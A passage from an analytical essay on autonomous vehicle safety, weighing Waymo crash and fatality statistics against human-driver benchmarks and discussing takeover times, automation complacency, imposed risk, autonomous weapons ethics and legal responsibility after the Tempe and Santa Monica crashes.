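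In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) dealt with this mismatch by reading each report. They began with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024 and had 977 incidents after removing duplicates. They then dropped incidents that happened off public roads or with the automation switched off, and those that involved no real crash.

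For each of the 736 remaining crashes, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, or 22%. Waymo cars with nobody at the wheel accounted for 64 of these, in about 50 million miles. The comparison group, everyone else driving in the same urban areas, covered 222 billion miles. Both mileage figures exclude freeways.

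| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% fewer (60% to 75% fewer) |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% fewer (68% to 89% fewer) |
| Hit another vehicle from behind | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 91% fewer (63% to 98% fewer) |
| Hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 40% fewer (65% fewer to 3% more) |
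| Involved a pedestrian | 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 76% fewer (97% fewer to 69% more) |
| Fatal | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | Too few to compare |

The main weakness is that the researchers had to judge which crashes people would report. But at the human rate, there would have been about 203 crashes over Waymo's mileage, so the difference would disappear only if about 139 of the 308 driverless Waymo incidents they left out should have been counted. That seems unlikely, especially since they counted every uncertain case against Waymo.

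IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin. The Austin figure comes from two crashes in 555,000 miles, compared with 1.9 expected at the human rate. Two crashes are compatible with a true rate from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times the human rate.

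Phantom braking, where a car brakes for nothing, should cause more drivers to run into Waymo's cars from behind. Drivers rear-end cars with ordinary automatic emergency braking about 20% more often than cars without it, but they rear-end Waymo's cars 40% less often than human-driven ones. The Waymo figure is based on only 13 crashes, and its confidence interval just includes no difference. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with frequent phantom braking in front of traffic.

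A crash report may not show whether a stop was needed. In Denver in August 2026, a driver ran into a car and pushed it into a stopped Waymo. Both drivers said the Waymo had stopped for no reason, while Waymo said it was yielding to a pedestrian, according to Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*. Police cited the rear driver for following too closely, which would have been correct whether or not the Waymo needed to stop.

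### Waymo's own comparison

Waymo publishes a larger comparison, covering 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or worse. The second figure implies three crashes, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. Waymo also reports seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with 93 expected. This result is much firmer than the one from the IIHS data, which included only one pedestrian crash.

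Waymo builds its human benchmark by taking police-recorded crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways, and dividing by the miles people drove there. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most, because crashes are more common in dense areas. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the police figure for those crashes by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without that correction, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. Waymo applies no such correction to serious injuries.

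The choice of benchmark matters most in San Francisco. Waymo's figure for human drivers there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than five times the 1.27 that Teoh and colleagues calculated. Their area includes Oakland and other places around the bay, while Waymo's cars drove mostly in the dense city, so a large gap is reasonable. Still, Waymo's claim of 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco depends heavily on the higher, adjusted benchmark. Against the lower one, its rate of 0.67 would be 47% below the human rate.

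Critics also point out that Waymo's cars are newer than most, so better brakes could account for some of the difference. Waymo cites a study it did with the reinsurer Swiss Re that compared insurance claims from 25 million miles of Waymo driving with those of people driving recent models. Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than those drivers, and 92% fewer than drivers in general, so the age of the car seems to explain little.

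Many of Waymo's cars also travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. In the IIHS data, 31 of the 64 cars had nobody inside. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbags inflate whether or not the car is occupied. Crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were also 82% less common.

The choice of cities is a harder problem. Experts told the Los Angeles Times that the data come from places with mild weather, where companies decide which roads their cars use. Comparing Waymo with people who drive in those same places is fairer, but it can't show whether Waymo is safer in snow, because neither group encountered any.

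Waymo's comparison also leaves out harm that its cars cause without contact. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a Waymo that took a wrong turn onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge in October 2025 and stopped in a lane. An SUV swerving around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo excludes freeway crashes and crashes in which nothing touches its car. Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment and found that when Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were almost always too cautious. In 48 of the 78, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

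### Miles without a death

Deaths are far rarer than injuries, so they take many more miles to measure. Suppose fatal crashes happen independently, at an average rate of λ per mile. The chance of having none in *n* miles is e^(−λ*n*). If a fleet drives *n* miles without a fatal crash, the usual upper limit on its true rate is the value at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

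e^(−λ*n*) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

A fleet that has driven 100 million miles without a death has, with 95% confidence, a death rate below about three per 100 million miles.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, starts from the US average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and they would have to do it without killing anyone.

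Even that would show only that the cars were no deadlier than average. To show an improvement, Kalra and Paddock used this formula:

*n* = λ_car × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ_human − λ_car))²

The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. If the cars are 20% safer than people, *n* is about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years for the same hundred cars. The required distance falls steeply as the cars get safer, because *n* is divided by the square of the difference between the two rates.

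The formula relies on an approximation that works poorly when deaths are few. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) makes this objection to RAND's estimate and to similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo, and proposes a method for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes. Driverless Future points out that RAND also counted deaths instead of fatal crashes, although one crash can kill several people. Counting crashes lowers the rate for human drivers by about 8%, which raises the required mileage by about 9%.

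### Why 271 million miles don't settle it

By June 2026 Waymo had driven almost exactly RAND's 275 million miles, but people had died in crashes involving its cars. In the first of these crashes, in San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, and a passenger in another car died, NBC Bay Area's Bigad Shaban reported. That September in Tempe, a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian, and another vehicle then struck the rider and fled, according to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025). The third death came after the June cut-off. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a driver in Dallas hit a man, who was thrown against a Waymo in the opposite lane.

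Waymo does not appear to have been at fault in any of them. They still belong in the comparison, because the figures for human drivers also include those who did nothing wrong.

The US average is also the wrong benchmark for city streets. Human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. This rate counts a fatal crash once for each vehicle involved, which is also how researchers count Waymo's crashes, so it is not directly comparable with RAND's figure of 1.09 deaths. The table lists how far a fleet with a given number of fatal crashes would have to drive to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is lower than each benchmark.

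| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed, if the human rate is 1.09 per 100 million | Miles needed, if it is 2.2 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 578 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 711 million | 352 million |
| 5 | 964 million | 477 million |

Human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles at the city rate, while Waymo had two. If Waymo's cars were exactly as deadly as human drivers, they would have two or fewer fatal crashes about 6% of the time, so the result narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The best estimate is that Waymo's cars have two-thirds fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, with an interval from 96% fewer to about 20% more.

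This calculation is rough because it applies an average for four urban areas to a fleet that drives in a different mix of places, and because the human figure includes trucks and motorcycles. Motorcyclists die at about 20 times the overall rate per mile, according to Kalra and Paddock, so a human figure for passenger cars alone would probably be lower and harder to beat.

Counting only crashes that Waymo caused would not make the answer much clearer. Waymo caused no fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles, so the 3/*n* rule puts its rate below 1.1 per 100 million miles, half the human rate for all fatal crashes. That would show Waymo is safer only if human drivers were at fault in more than half of their fatal crashes. This is plausible, since no other driver is involved when a car hits a tree, but confirming it would take a separate, careful count of the crashes humans caused.

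### Failure rates too low to test

Engineers faced this problem with aircraft software long before driverless cars. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli considered systems that should fail catastrophically no more than once in a billion hours. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this takes three billion hours of failure-free testing. Ten thousand copies running day and night would need 34 years. Building several versions of the software doesn't solve this, because no practical test could show that they fail independently enough.

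Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If a system has run for *t* hours without failing, and every failure rate seemed equally plausible before the test, the probability that it will run for another *s* hours without failing is *t* / (*t* + *s*). After 1,000 hours without failing, it has an even chance of running for another 1,000, but only about one chance in a million of running for another billion.

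Human driving is far less reliable than that, so it is possible to test a car against human drivers. A test against Steven Shladover's figure of one fatal crash every 3.6 million hours would take about 11 million hours of driving without a fatal crash. Understanding AI estimates that Waymo drove more than 100 million miles in seven months. At that pace and an average of 25 mph, its fleet would drive 11 million hours in under two years.

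The 1993 limit does apply to the target set by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, which is no more than one death per billion hours. Road data may soon show that a car is safer than human drivers, but showing that it meets this target would take about 75 billion miles of driving, or more than 400 years at Waymo's pace.

### Rare situations

Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that much of the remaining danger may come from a huge number of situations that are each extremely rare. If so, fixing the ones a company has already encountered would do little to reduce the danger from the rest.

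Suppose two fleets each start with one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so their early records look the same. In the first fleet, ten kinds of situation cause all the fatal crashes, each once per billion miles, while in the second there are 10,000 kinds, each causing one per trillion miles. Both companies fix every problem after the first death. After three billion miles, the first company will have fixed about 95% of its fatal situations and the second about 0.3%.

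This argument weakens predictions of steady improvement more than it weakens the crash record. A fleet's death rate already reflects rare situations in proportion to how often they come up. But when the fleet moves to a new city or type of road, the situations change, and the old rate may no longer apply.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles of published comparisons, for example, include no freeway driving, and its cars have recently had trouble there. On 19 November 2026 the company filed two recalls, one for cars that entered closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where a person directs traffic, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. In one collision, a Waymo was following a police officer's directions when something briefly blocked its view of the officer. California had already banned Waymo from its freeways after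 a series of cars drove into active construction zones, and the company then stopped using freeways across the country. Nobody was hurt in the closed lanes, but roadworks aren't unusual on freeways.

The 3/*n* rule assumes that fatal crashes are independent, which is reasonable for separate human drivers. But if every car in a fleet has the same hidden fault, many people could die in one day after years of good results, and the formula doesn't account for that risk.

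### A record made by older software

Waymo's figures combine every version of its software since it began driving without anyone at the wheel. The company says this is normal in safety research and that splitting the miles by version would leave too few crashes to analyse. It also says most of the miles are recent because the fleet has grown so fast. Both points are fair, but the crash rate of the version now carrying passengers could still differ from the combined rate.

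Suppose a version has driven 43 million miles in three months of service. At the human rate, we would expect about one fatal crash over that distance. A version exactly as deadly as human drivers would have none about 39% of the time, so a record with no fatal crashes would be very weak evidence that the version is safer.

A software update doesn't always do what its developer expects. NHTSA is investigating whether a late-2025 update failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. The Straits Times reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said the fix was in place.

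Injury data offer a partial answer because they accumulate much faster than data on deaths. Over 10 million miles, which Waymo drives in less than a month, human drivers would have about 16 crashes that set off an airbag. At Waymo's average rate, its cars would have about three. If a new version had nine or fewer, that would be good evidence that it still had such crashes less often than people do. A serious new fault in ordinary driving would probably show up within weeks, though a fault that appears only in rare situations might not.

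### Evidence besides deaths

Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone, so it combines them with serious injuries. Its cars had three crashes with a serious injury or worse, when 58 were expected, and that difference is far too large to be explained by chance. If deaths alone fell in the same proportion, the cars would save many lives.

Waymo's own record gives some reason to doubt that deaths will fall by as much as 95%. Its city figures imply that two of the three crashes were in San Francisco and one was in the Phoenix area, which includes Tempe, so two of them are probably the fatal crashes of 2025. Among human drivers, only about one in ten crashes this severe is fatal, going by the IIHS and Waymo benchmarks. Three crashes are far too few to establish a pattern, but a higher share of fatal crashes is plausible. A car that avoids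 most of the crashes it could cause is left with those that other people cause, and these can be very violent, as when a speeding driver hits a queue of stopped cars.

Simulation can test dangerous situations without waiting for them to happen. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This supports the claim that the cars would prevent many ordinary human errors. The test can't reveal new kinds of crash that only a driverless car would cause, because it used crashes that people had caused.

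Engineers also learn about a car from design work and tests before it drives in public. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that RAND ignored everything about a car except its mileage. The author proposes asking instead how much driving adds to the confidence that this earlier work gives developers.

A simplified example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose there are only two possibilities: the cars are as deadly as human drivers, or they are five times safer. After *n* miles and *k* fatal crashes, the odds that they are as deadly become

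new odds = old odds × 5^*k* × e^(−(λ_human − λ_safer) × *n*)

Each fatal crash multiplies those odds by five, and each mile without one reduces them slightly. With Waymo's two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles and the city rate of 2.2 per 100 million miles, the odds fall to about a fifth of their starting value. Someone who was 50% confident that the cars are safer would now be about 83% confident, and someone who started at 90% would be about 98% confident.

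Whether the road record is convincing therefore depends on the prior evidence. If the starting figure comes from the developer, an outsider has to trust the developer's tests. The independently analysed injury data would be a better source, though its mileage figures still come from Waymo.

### Other companies' cars

None of this evidence shows that a Tesla or a Zoox is safe, because their software, sensors and operating limits are different. Tesla's cars have no lidar, for instance. William Riggs, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of San Francisco, told the Los Angeles Times that the best technology is crashing less often than human drivers, but that nobody can yet say the same of the industry as a whole.

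Waymo notes that researchers often pool data from several manufacturers when they study features such as automatic emergency braking. Pooled data can show that a technology helps on average even if one manufacturer's system is bad, but a regulator has to decide whether to license a particular system. Cruise's cars were in 50 of the 159 police-reportable crashes that Teoh and colleagues identified. Because Cruise did not publish comparable mileage, they couldn't calculate whether its crash rate was higher than Waymo's.

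Waymo could soon have enough data to answer the question about deaths on city streets. Counting the Dallas crash, its cars would need about 352 million miles with no further fatal crashes, which they would reach around the end of 2026 at their recent pace. An independent body should fix the mileage, the benchmark and the rules for counting crashes before it looks at the result, because checking after every million miles and stopping at the first good result would too often produce one by luck. The body would need passenger-car death rates for the same streets, and it should repeat the test for freeways and for cities with snow. Each major software release would also need its own check against injury and airbag data.

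The calculation can't be done for the other companies until they publish their mileage. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require companies to report mileage by month and location, with separate figures for driving with and without a human supervisor.

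## Human supervision, imposed risk and responsibility for a death

A crash record for supervised cars measures the software and the supervisor together, because an alert person can prevent crashes that the software would have caused. In many safety arguments, the supervisor counts as the one who really decides. This is realistic only if people can notice an error and correct it in time.

### Seconds to take over

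Some cars drive themselves on certain roads while the driver watches a film, then alert the driver to take over when they reach a situation they can't handle. The time budget is how long the driver has between the alert and a collision, and the takeover time is how long the driver needs to start controlling the car.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles on handovers of vehicle control. It defines the takeover time as ending with the driver's first conscious input, such as a clear turn of the wheel or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. Across 520 published cases, study averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. The mean was 1.14 seconds in 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers.

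At 45 mph, a car travels about 55 metres in 2.72 seconds, the mean time drivers take to respond to a request to take over. It then needs another 29 metres to stop at 7 metres per second squared, so the request would have to come at least 84 metres before the hazard. In Tempe, Uber's software identified the emergency when the car was about 22 metres away. Some drivers take far longer than the mean to respond, so allowing only the mean time would leave them with no time to act.

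Giving drivers more time to take over helps only up to a point. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) found that a fixed budget of seven seconds often failed to meet drivers' needs for safety and comfort, especially in complex conditions. At 30 metres per second, a car travels 210 metres in seven seconds, about twice the lidar range that McAllister and colleagues assumed in 2017. To give that much notice, the car has to predict trouble long before its sensors can confirm it, and Liang and colleagues warn that drivers may dismiss very early requests as false alarms.

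Real cars can give much less notice. In road tests reported in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars asked the driver to take over, on average, 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before they left their lane. Few drivers who waited for those requests could have kept the car in its lane. A human supervisor is useful in a sudden emergency only if they are already watching the road.

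### Watching a machine that rarely fails

The operator of Uber's test car was supposed to be watching the road. The NTSB found that she had a clear line of sight to Elaine Herzberg for the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, and that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding in time to prevent it.

Instead, her phone streamed a television show for the whole trip. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. She had already completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself.

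The NTSB called this a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh demonstrated it in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Their volunteers did several flight-simulation tasks at once while software monitored the engine. After about 20 minutes, people whose software had constant reliability were much worse at noticing its failures than people whose software had varying reliability. When monitoring was their only task, they noticed failures well.

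This suggests that supervisors should have nothing else to do. Until autumn 2017 Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events, but it then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. That person sometimes had to look away from the road to use a tablet, although the operator in the fatal crash wasn't using hers just before it happened.

Uber also had cameras pointed at its operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018 the company caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules, dismissed nine and retrained the rest. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's video before the crash. When testing resumed, Uber went back to two people per car and added a camera system that alerts the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds.

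Such measures probably help, but supervision gets harder as the software improves. If a car needs human intervention once every 10,000 hours, a full-time supervisor will wait about five years for the first emergency. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail.

People who are paying attention may still defer to the machine. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some volunteers in a simulated cockpit a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, those volunteers responded correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for people who had no aid. When it gave a wrong instruction, they followed it about 65% of the time, even though other instruments contradicted it. *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette and colleagues, 2016)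 reports that all 26 participants in a staged fire followed a guide robot, although half had watched it navigate badly a few minutes earlier.

Deference matters most when there is time to think, as there may be for an officer who approves targets proposed by software. The officer can correct the software only with some independent evidence about the target and enough time to weigh it. Without those, the officer's approval adds very little protection.

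### What remote staff can do

A driverless taxi has nobody on board to take over, but its operator has staff elsewhere who can help it. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) defines remote assistance as information or advice that a person at a distance gives to a driverless vehicle, which still does the driving.

Remote help suits problems that can wait, such as a blocked lane or a confusing set of cones, but the remote person can also be wrong. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes a case in Austin, Texs, in January 2026. A Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car prompted an agent in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the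 bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

The car was right to stop, but the human agent told it to continue. Engineers often propose that a machine should defer to a person when it is uncertain, but that improves safety only if the person is more reliable than the machine at the judgment in question. A fixed rule could have helped here by keeping the car stopped until its own sensors showed that the stop arms had folded away, regardless of the agent's answer.

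Remote staff can do even less in a sudden emergency. A car that brakes from 17 mph at 8 metres per second squared stops in just under a second, less time than most people would need to look at a video feed and react. The car has to use its own estimates to decide whether to brake, so the company needs to justify the risk without relying on a human to step in.

### Deaths that would not otherwise have happened

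Driverless cars could cut road deaths and still kill people who would have lived. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, quotes a neurosurgeon's figure of more than 39,000 US road deaths in a year. Suppose driverless cars cut 39,000 deaths to 7,800, and half of those 7,800 would have survived with human drivers. The cars would have saved 35,100 people and killed 3,900 others.

TCAS also puts some people at risk to save others, though on a much smaller scale, and all of them are on aircraft that benefit from the system. A pedestrian, however, may die in a crash caused by a taxi service she never used.

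Schneier, a security expert, also quotes a co-writer of the book *Driving Intelligence*, who compares tests of driverless cars with drug trials. The writer argues that if people died in a trial of a new cancer drug, the company couldn't escape the rules by pointing out that people would have died of cancer anyway. Likewise, carmakers should not excuse deaths by citing the crashes human drivers cause.

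Readers of Schneier's blog replied that this misdescribes drug trials. People do die in cancer trials, and researchers compare deaths among those who got the drug with deaths among those who didn't, and stop the trial if the drug is doing harm. The neurosurgeon adds that they also stop a trial when the benefit is so large that to keep giving anyone a placebo would be unethical, and argues that driverless cars have reached that point.

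The replies are right about how researchers judge a drug, but trials have other protections that road tests often lack. Patients agree to take part, an ethics committee reviews the plan, and in large trials an independent board usually monitors the deaths. Herzberg had not agreed to take part in Uber's tests, and Arizona had no safety-focused process for approving them, which the NTSB counted among the state's failings. Uber's software was also too immature for anyone to claim that it drove better than people.

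The comparison therefore supports independent approval of road tests and a proper investigation of each death, but not stopping every programme in which someone dies, because the same rule would require regulators to close the roads to human drivers.

### When it is permissible to impose a small risk

Almost everyone imposes some risk of death on strangers, for instance by driving to work. A moral rule against imposing any risk without consent would forbid most of ordinary life, so philosophers have tried to explain what makes some of these risks acceptable.

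One answer is to consider each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be hurt. If driverless cars lower everyone's chance of dying, each person has a reason to accept them, including those who later die. In the example above, with a US population of about 340 million, the average person's yearly risk would fall from about one in 8,700 to one in 44,000. Johann Frick defends this kind of reasoning in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), arguing that it can be right to give children a vaccine that offers each of them the best chance of survival, even though a few will almost certainly die.

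The opposing view judges a policy by what happens to the people it harms. The policy will kill someone, and her complaint is about losing her life, however small her risk was beforehand. This view takes the victim seriously, but it would also condemn building bridges and running ambulance services, which eventually kill someone too. Few people think the builders and drivers wrong those victims merely by going ahead.

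Frick's argument depends on nobody knowing in advance who the victims will be. If doctors knew that a vaccine would kill the children with a certain gene, they could not tell those children that it improved their chances. The same applies to a car that is safer on average but worse at detecting people in wheelchairs. It may raise their risk while lowering everyone else's, and an average death rate would not show this. A company could keep using the argument by never testing for such differences, so anyone who relies on it ought to look for groups whose risk goes up.

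Schoolchildren may be one such group. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the Austin school district recorded 23 cases of Waymos illegally passing school buses, some after a recall meant to fix the fault. Philip Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo performs perhaps ten times worse than human drivers around school buses, but Waymo says it is safer than human drivers there too. Even if Koopman is right, a child's total risk could have fallen, because children also cross roads where there is no bus. But nobody has published figures for children's risk alone.

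Sven Ove Hansson argues in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Ordinary driving roughly fits, because most people both impose the risk and benefit from the roads. A taxi company's tests fit less well if residents of a few districts bear the risk while the company keeps most of the benefit.

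Giving those residents some say would make the arrangement fairer. School districts in Austin and Atlanta asked Waymo not to operate while children were travelling to and from school, and Austin had to repeat its request. Pausing for a few hours a day would have meant fewer rides for Waymo, but that would have been a modest sacrifice for fixing the fault before exposing more children to it. Compensation also helps, though it can't restore a life. A 2018 British law requires the insurer of a self-driving car to pay the victims of a crash the car causes, and the insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

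### A weapon that selects a person

This reasoning is much harder to apply to a weapon that picks out people to attack. Suppose a car designed to avoid pedestrians has a one in ten million chance of hitting each one it passes. If a weapon attacks everyone it rates as 95% likely to be a combatant, and its ratings are well calibrated, about five of every 100 people it attacks will be civilians. Each of those civilians faces a high chance of death because the weapon is working as designed.

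The braking rule can also set a threshold for firing. If killing a civilian is 999 times as bad as sparing a combatant, the weapon should attack only when the probability that its target is a combatant exceeds 99.9%. At that threshold, about one in every 1,000 attacks would kill a civilian. Article 50 of the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but it gives no percentage.

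Soldiers also act on uncertain judgements and kill civilians by mistake. If an autonomous weapon made fewer mistakes, every civilian in the area might face a lower risk of being killed, as judged before the attack, just as every pedestrian might face a lower risk with driverless cars. That is the best moral argument for such weapons, and Cummings's call for a ban does not fully answer it.

Autonomous weapons still differ from self-driving cars in three ways. The people at risk usually gain nothing from the attacker's war, so Hansson's condition is hard to meet. A weapon's strike is deliberate and hits the victim because she resembles someone else, whereas a car's collision is an accident. And the claim that the weapons make fewer mistakes needs evidence, which is scarce because no military publishes anything like Waymo's mileage and injury data. All three differences apply less strongly to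 a ship's defence against missiles.

### The Santa Monica crash

Comparing a machine with "a human driver" does not specify which driver. A crash near a school in California has made the choice a practical question for regulators.

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of her elementary school. According to the NTSB, five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and a large SUV. The Waymo, travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her near its right headlight. She had minor injuries. Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) reported that, according to police, she had crossed away from the crosswalk and the crossing guard.

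Waymo said in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before contact. It estimated that a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. A car at 14 mph has more than five times the kinetic energy it has at 6 mph.

Waymo's comparison is demanding in that its imaginary driver is never drunk, tired or distracted, and is always looking at the hazard. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) also says that older methods tend to overestimate how long people take to respond in fast-developing situations, an error Waymo's own model is meant to correct.

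But the model assumes that the human would also have been driving at 17 mph. Koopman argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that a careful and competent driver would have adjusted to the children, the crossing guard and the queue of parents' cars before any child ran out. He points out that a child appearing between cars at school drop-off is not unusual. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), he adds that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

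Waymo's own figures allow a rough test of this objection. For equally hard braking, a given distance reduces the square of a car's speed by a fixed amount. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph reduces it by 17² − 6², or 253, and the square root of 253 is about 15.9. A Waymo that approached at less than about 15.9 mph and braked equally hard would therefore have stopped before reaching the girl, if she had appeared at the same distance. The car had left a 15 mph zone only about 40 feet earlier.

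The same calculation can be applied to the slower-reacting human in Waymo's model. By Waymo's estimate, that driver would have slowed only from 17 to 14 mph, which implies braking about a quarter of a second later than the car. With that delay, the driver would have stopped in time from about 12 mph. A driver with ordinary reflexes could therefore have done better than the Waymo by driving cautiously, but would have done worse if hurrying.

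These sums show that the result depended at least as much on the car's speed before it detected the girl as on how quickly it braked afterwards. They ignore small changes in timing, such as where she would have been when a slower car arrived. They also don't show that 17 mph was careless, since the limit there was 25 mph and many human drivers would have gone faster.

A planner that weighs probabilities could slow down in case a child is hidden behind a parked car. The NTSB has not said what probability, if any, Waymo's software estimated.

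NHTSA opened an investigation five days after the crash. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), it said it would examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. The agency asked how Waymo's cars identify school zones and groups of children, but the answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply. The NTSB has not yet given a probable cause. A Reuters report of 9 November in The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, mentions the Santa Monica investigation but gives no result, and neither agency appears to have announced one since.

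#### Average, attentive or careful

The average driver is an easier standard for a self-driving car to beat than a sober, attentive one, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Suppose drunk drivers cause 30% of road deaths in 2% of the miles. Everyone else's death rate per mile would then be about 71% of the average, so a car 10% safer than average would cause about a quarter more deaths per mile than a sober driver. Replacing all drivers with such cars would still save lives, but a sober driver who switched to one would put other people at greater risk.

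Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* compares two stricter standards, an always attentive driver and the careful and competent driver Koopman prefers. The attentive driver is easier to simulate because engineers mainly have to model reaction and braking. How fast a careful driver would go is a matter of judgement, and people who know that a child ran out will tend to think the danger was obvious.

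Koopman also wants companies to meet the standard crash by crash, because he doubts that good statistics alone will win public trust. Courts already judge human drivers this way, and a surgeon with an excellent record is still answerable for a careless operation. But a regulator that withdrew every system that did worse than a careful human in any crash would ban cars that prevented far more deaths than they caused. It makes more sense to use overall death and injury rates to decide whether the cars may operate, and a comparison with a careful driver to decide whether the company has to answer for a particular crash.

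### Who answered for the death in Tempe

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly be held responsible for the errors of a truly autonomous weapon, since neither its programmers nor its commander would control its actions. In Tempe, prosecutors did charge someone, though it is debatable whether they chose the right party.

In March 2019 the county attorney who reviewed the case found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. In 2020 a grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. Uber had reached a private settlement with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash.

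The operator had failed to do her job, but other people had decided to delay braking for a second, switch off Volvo's automatic braking, remove the second operator and leave the camera footage unwatched. Madeleine Elish calls this pattern a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that name. The nearest human takes the blame for a failure of the whole system, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

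Criminal law is poorly suited to such cases because a conviction usually requires showing that one person was grossly careless, and dozens of people may have contributed to a design decision. Civil courts can divide responsibility. In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible and the driver two-thirds responsible for a fatal 2019 crash in which the driver had looked down for his phone while using Autopilot. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, mostly in punitive damages.

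### British, German, UN and US rules

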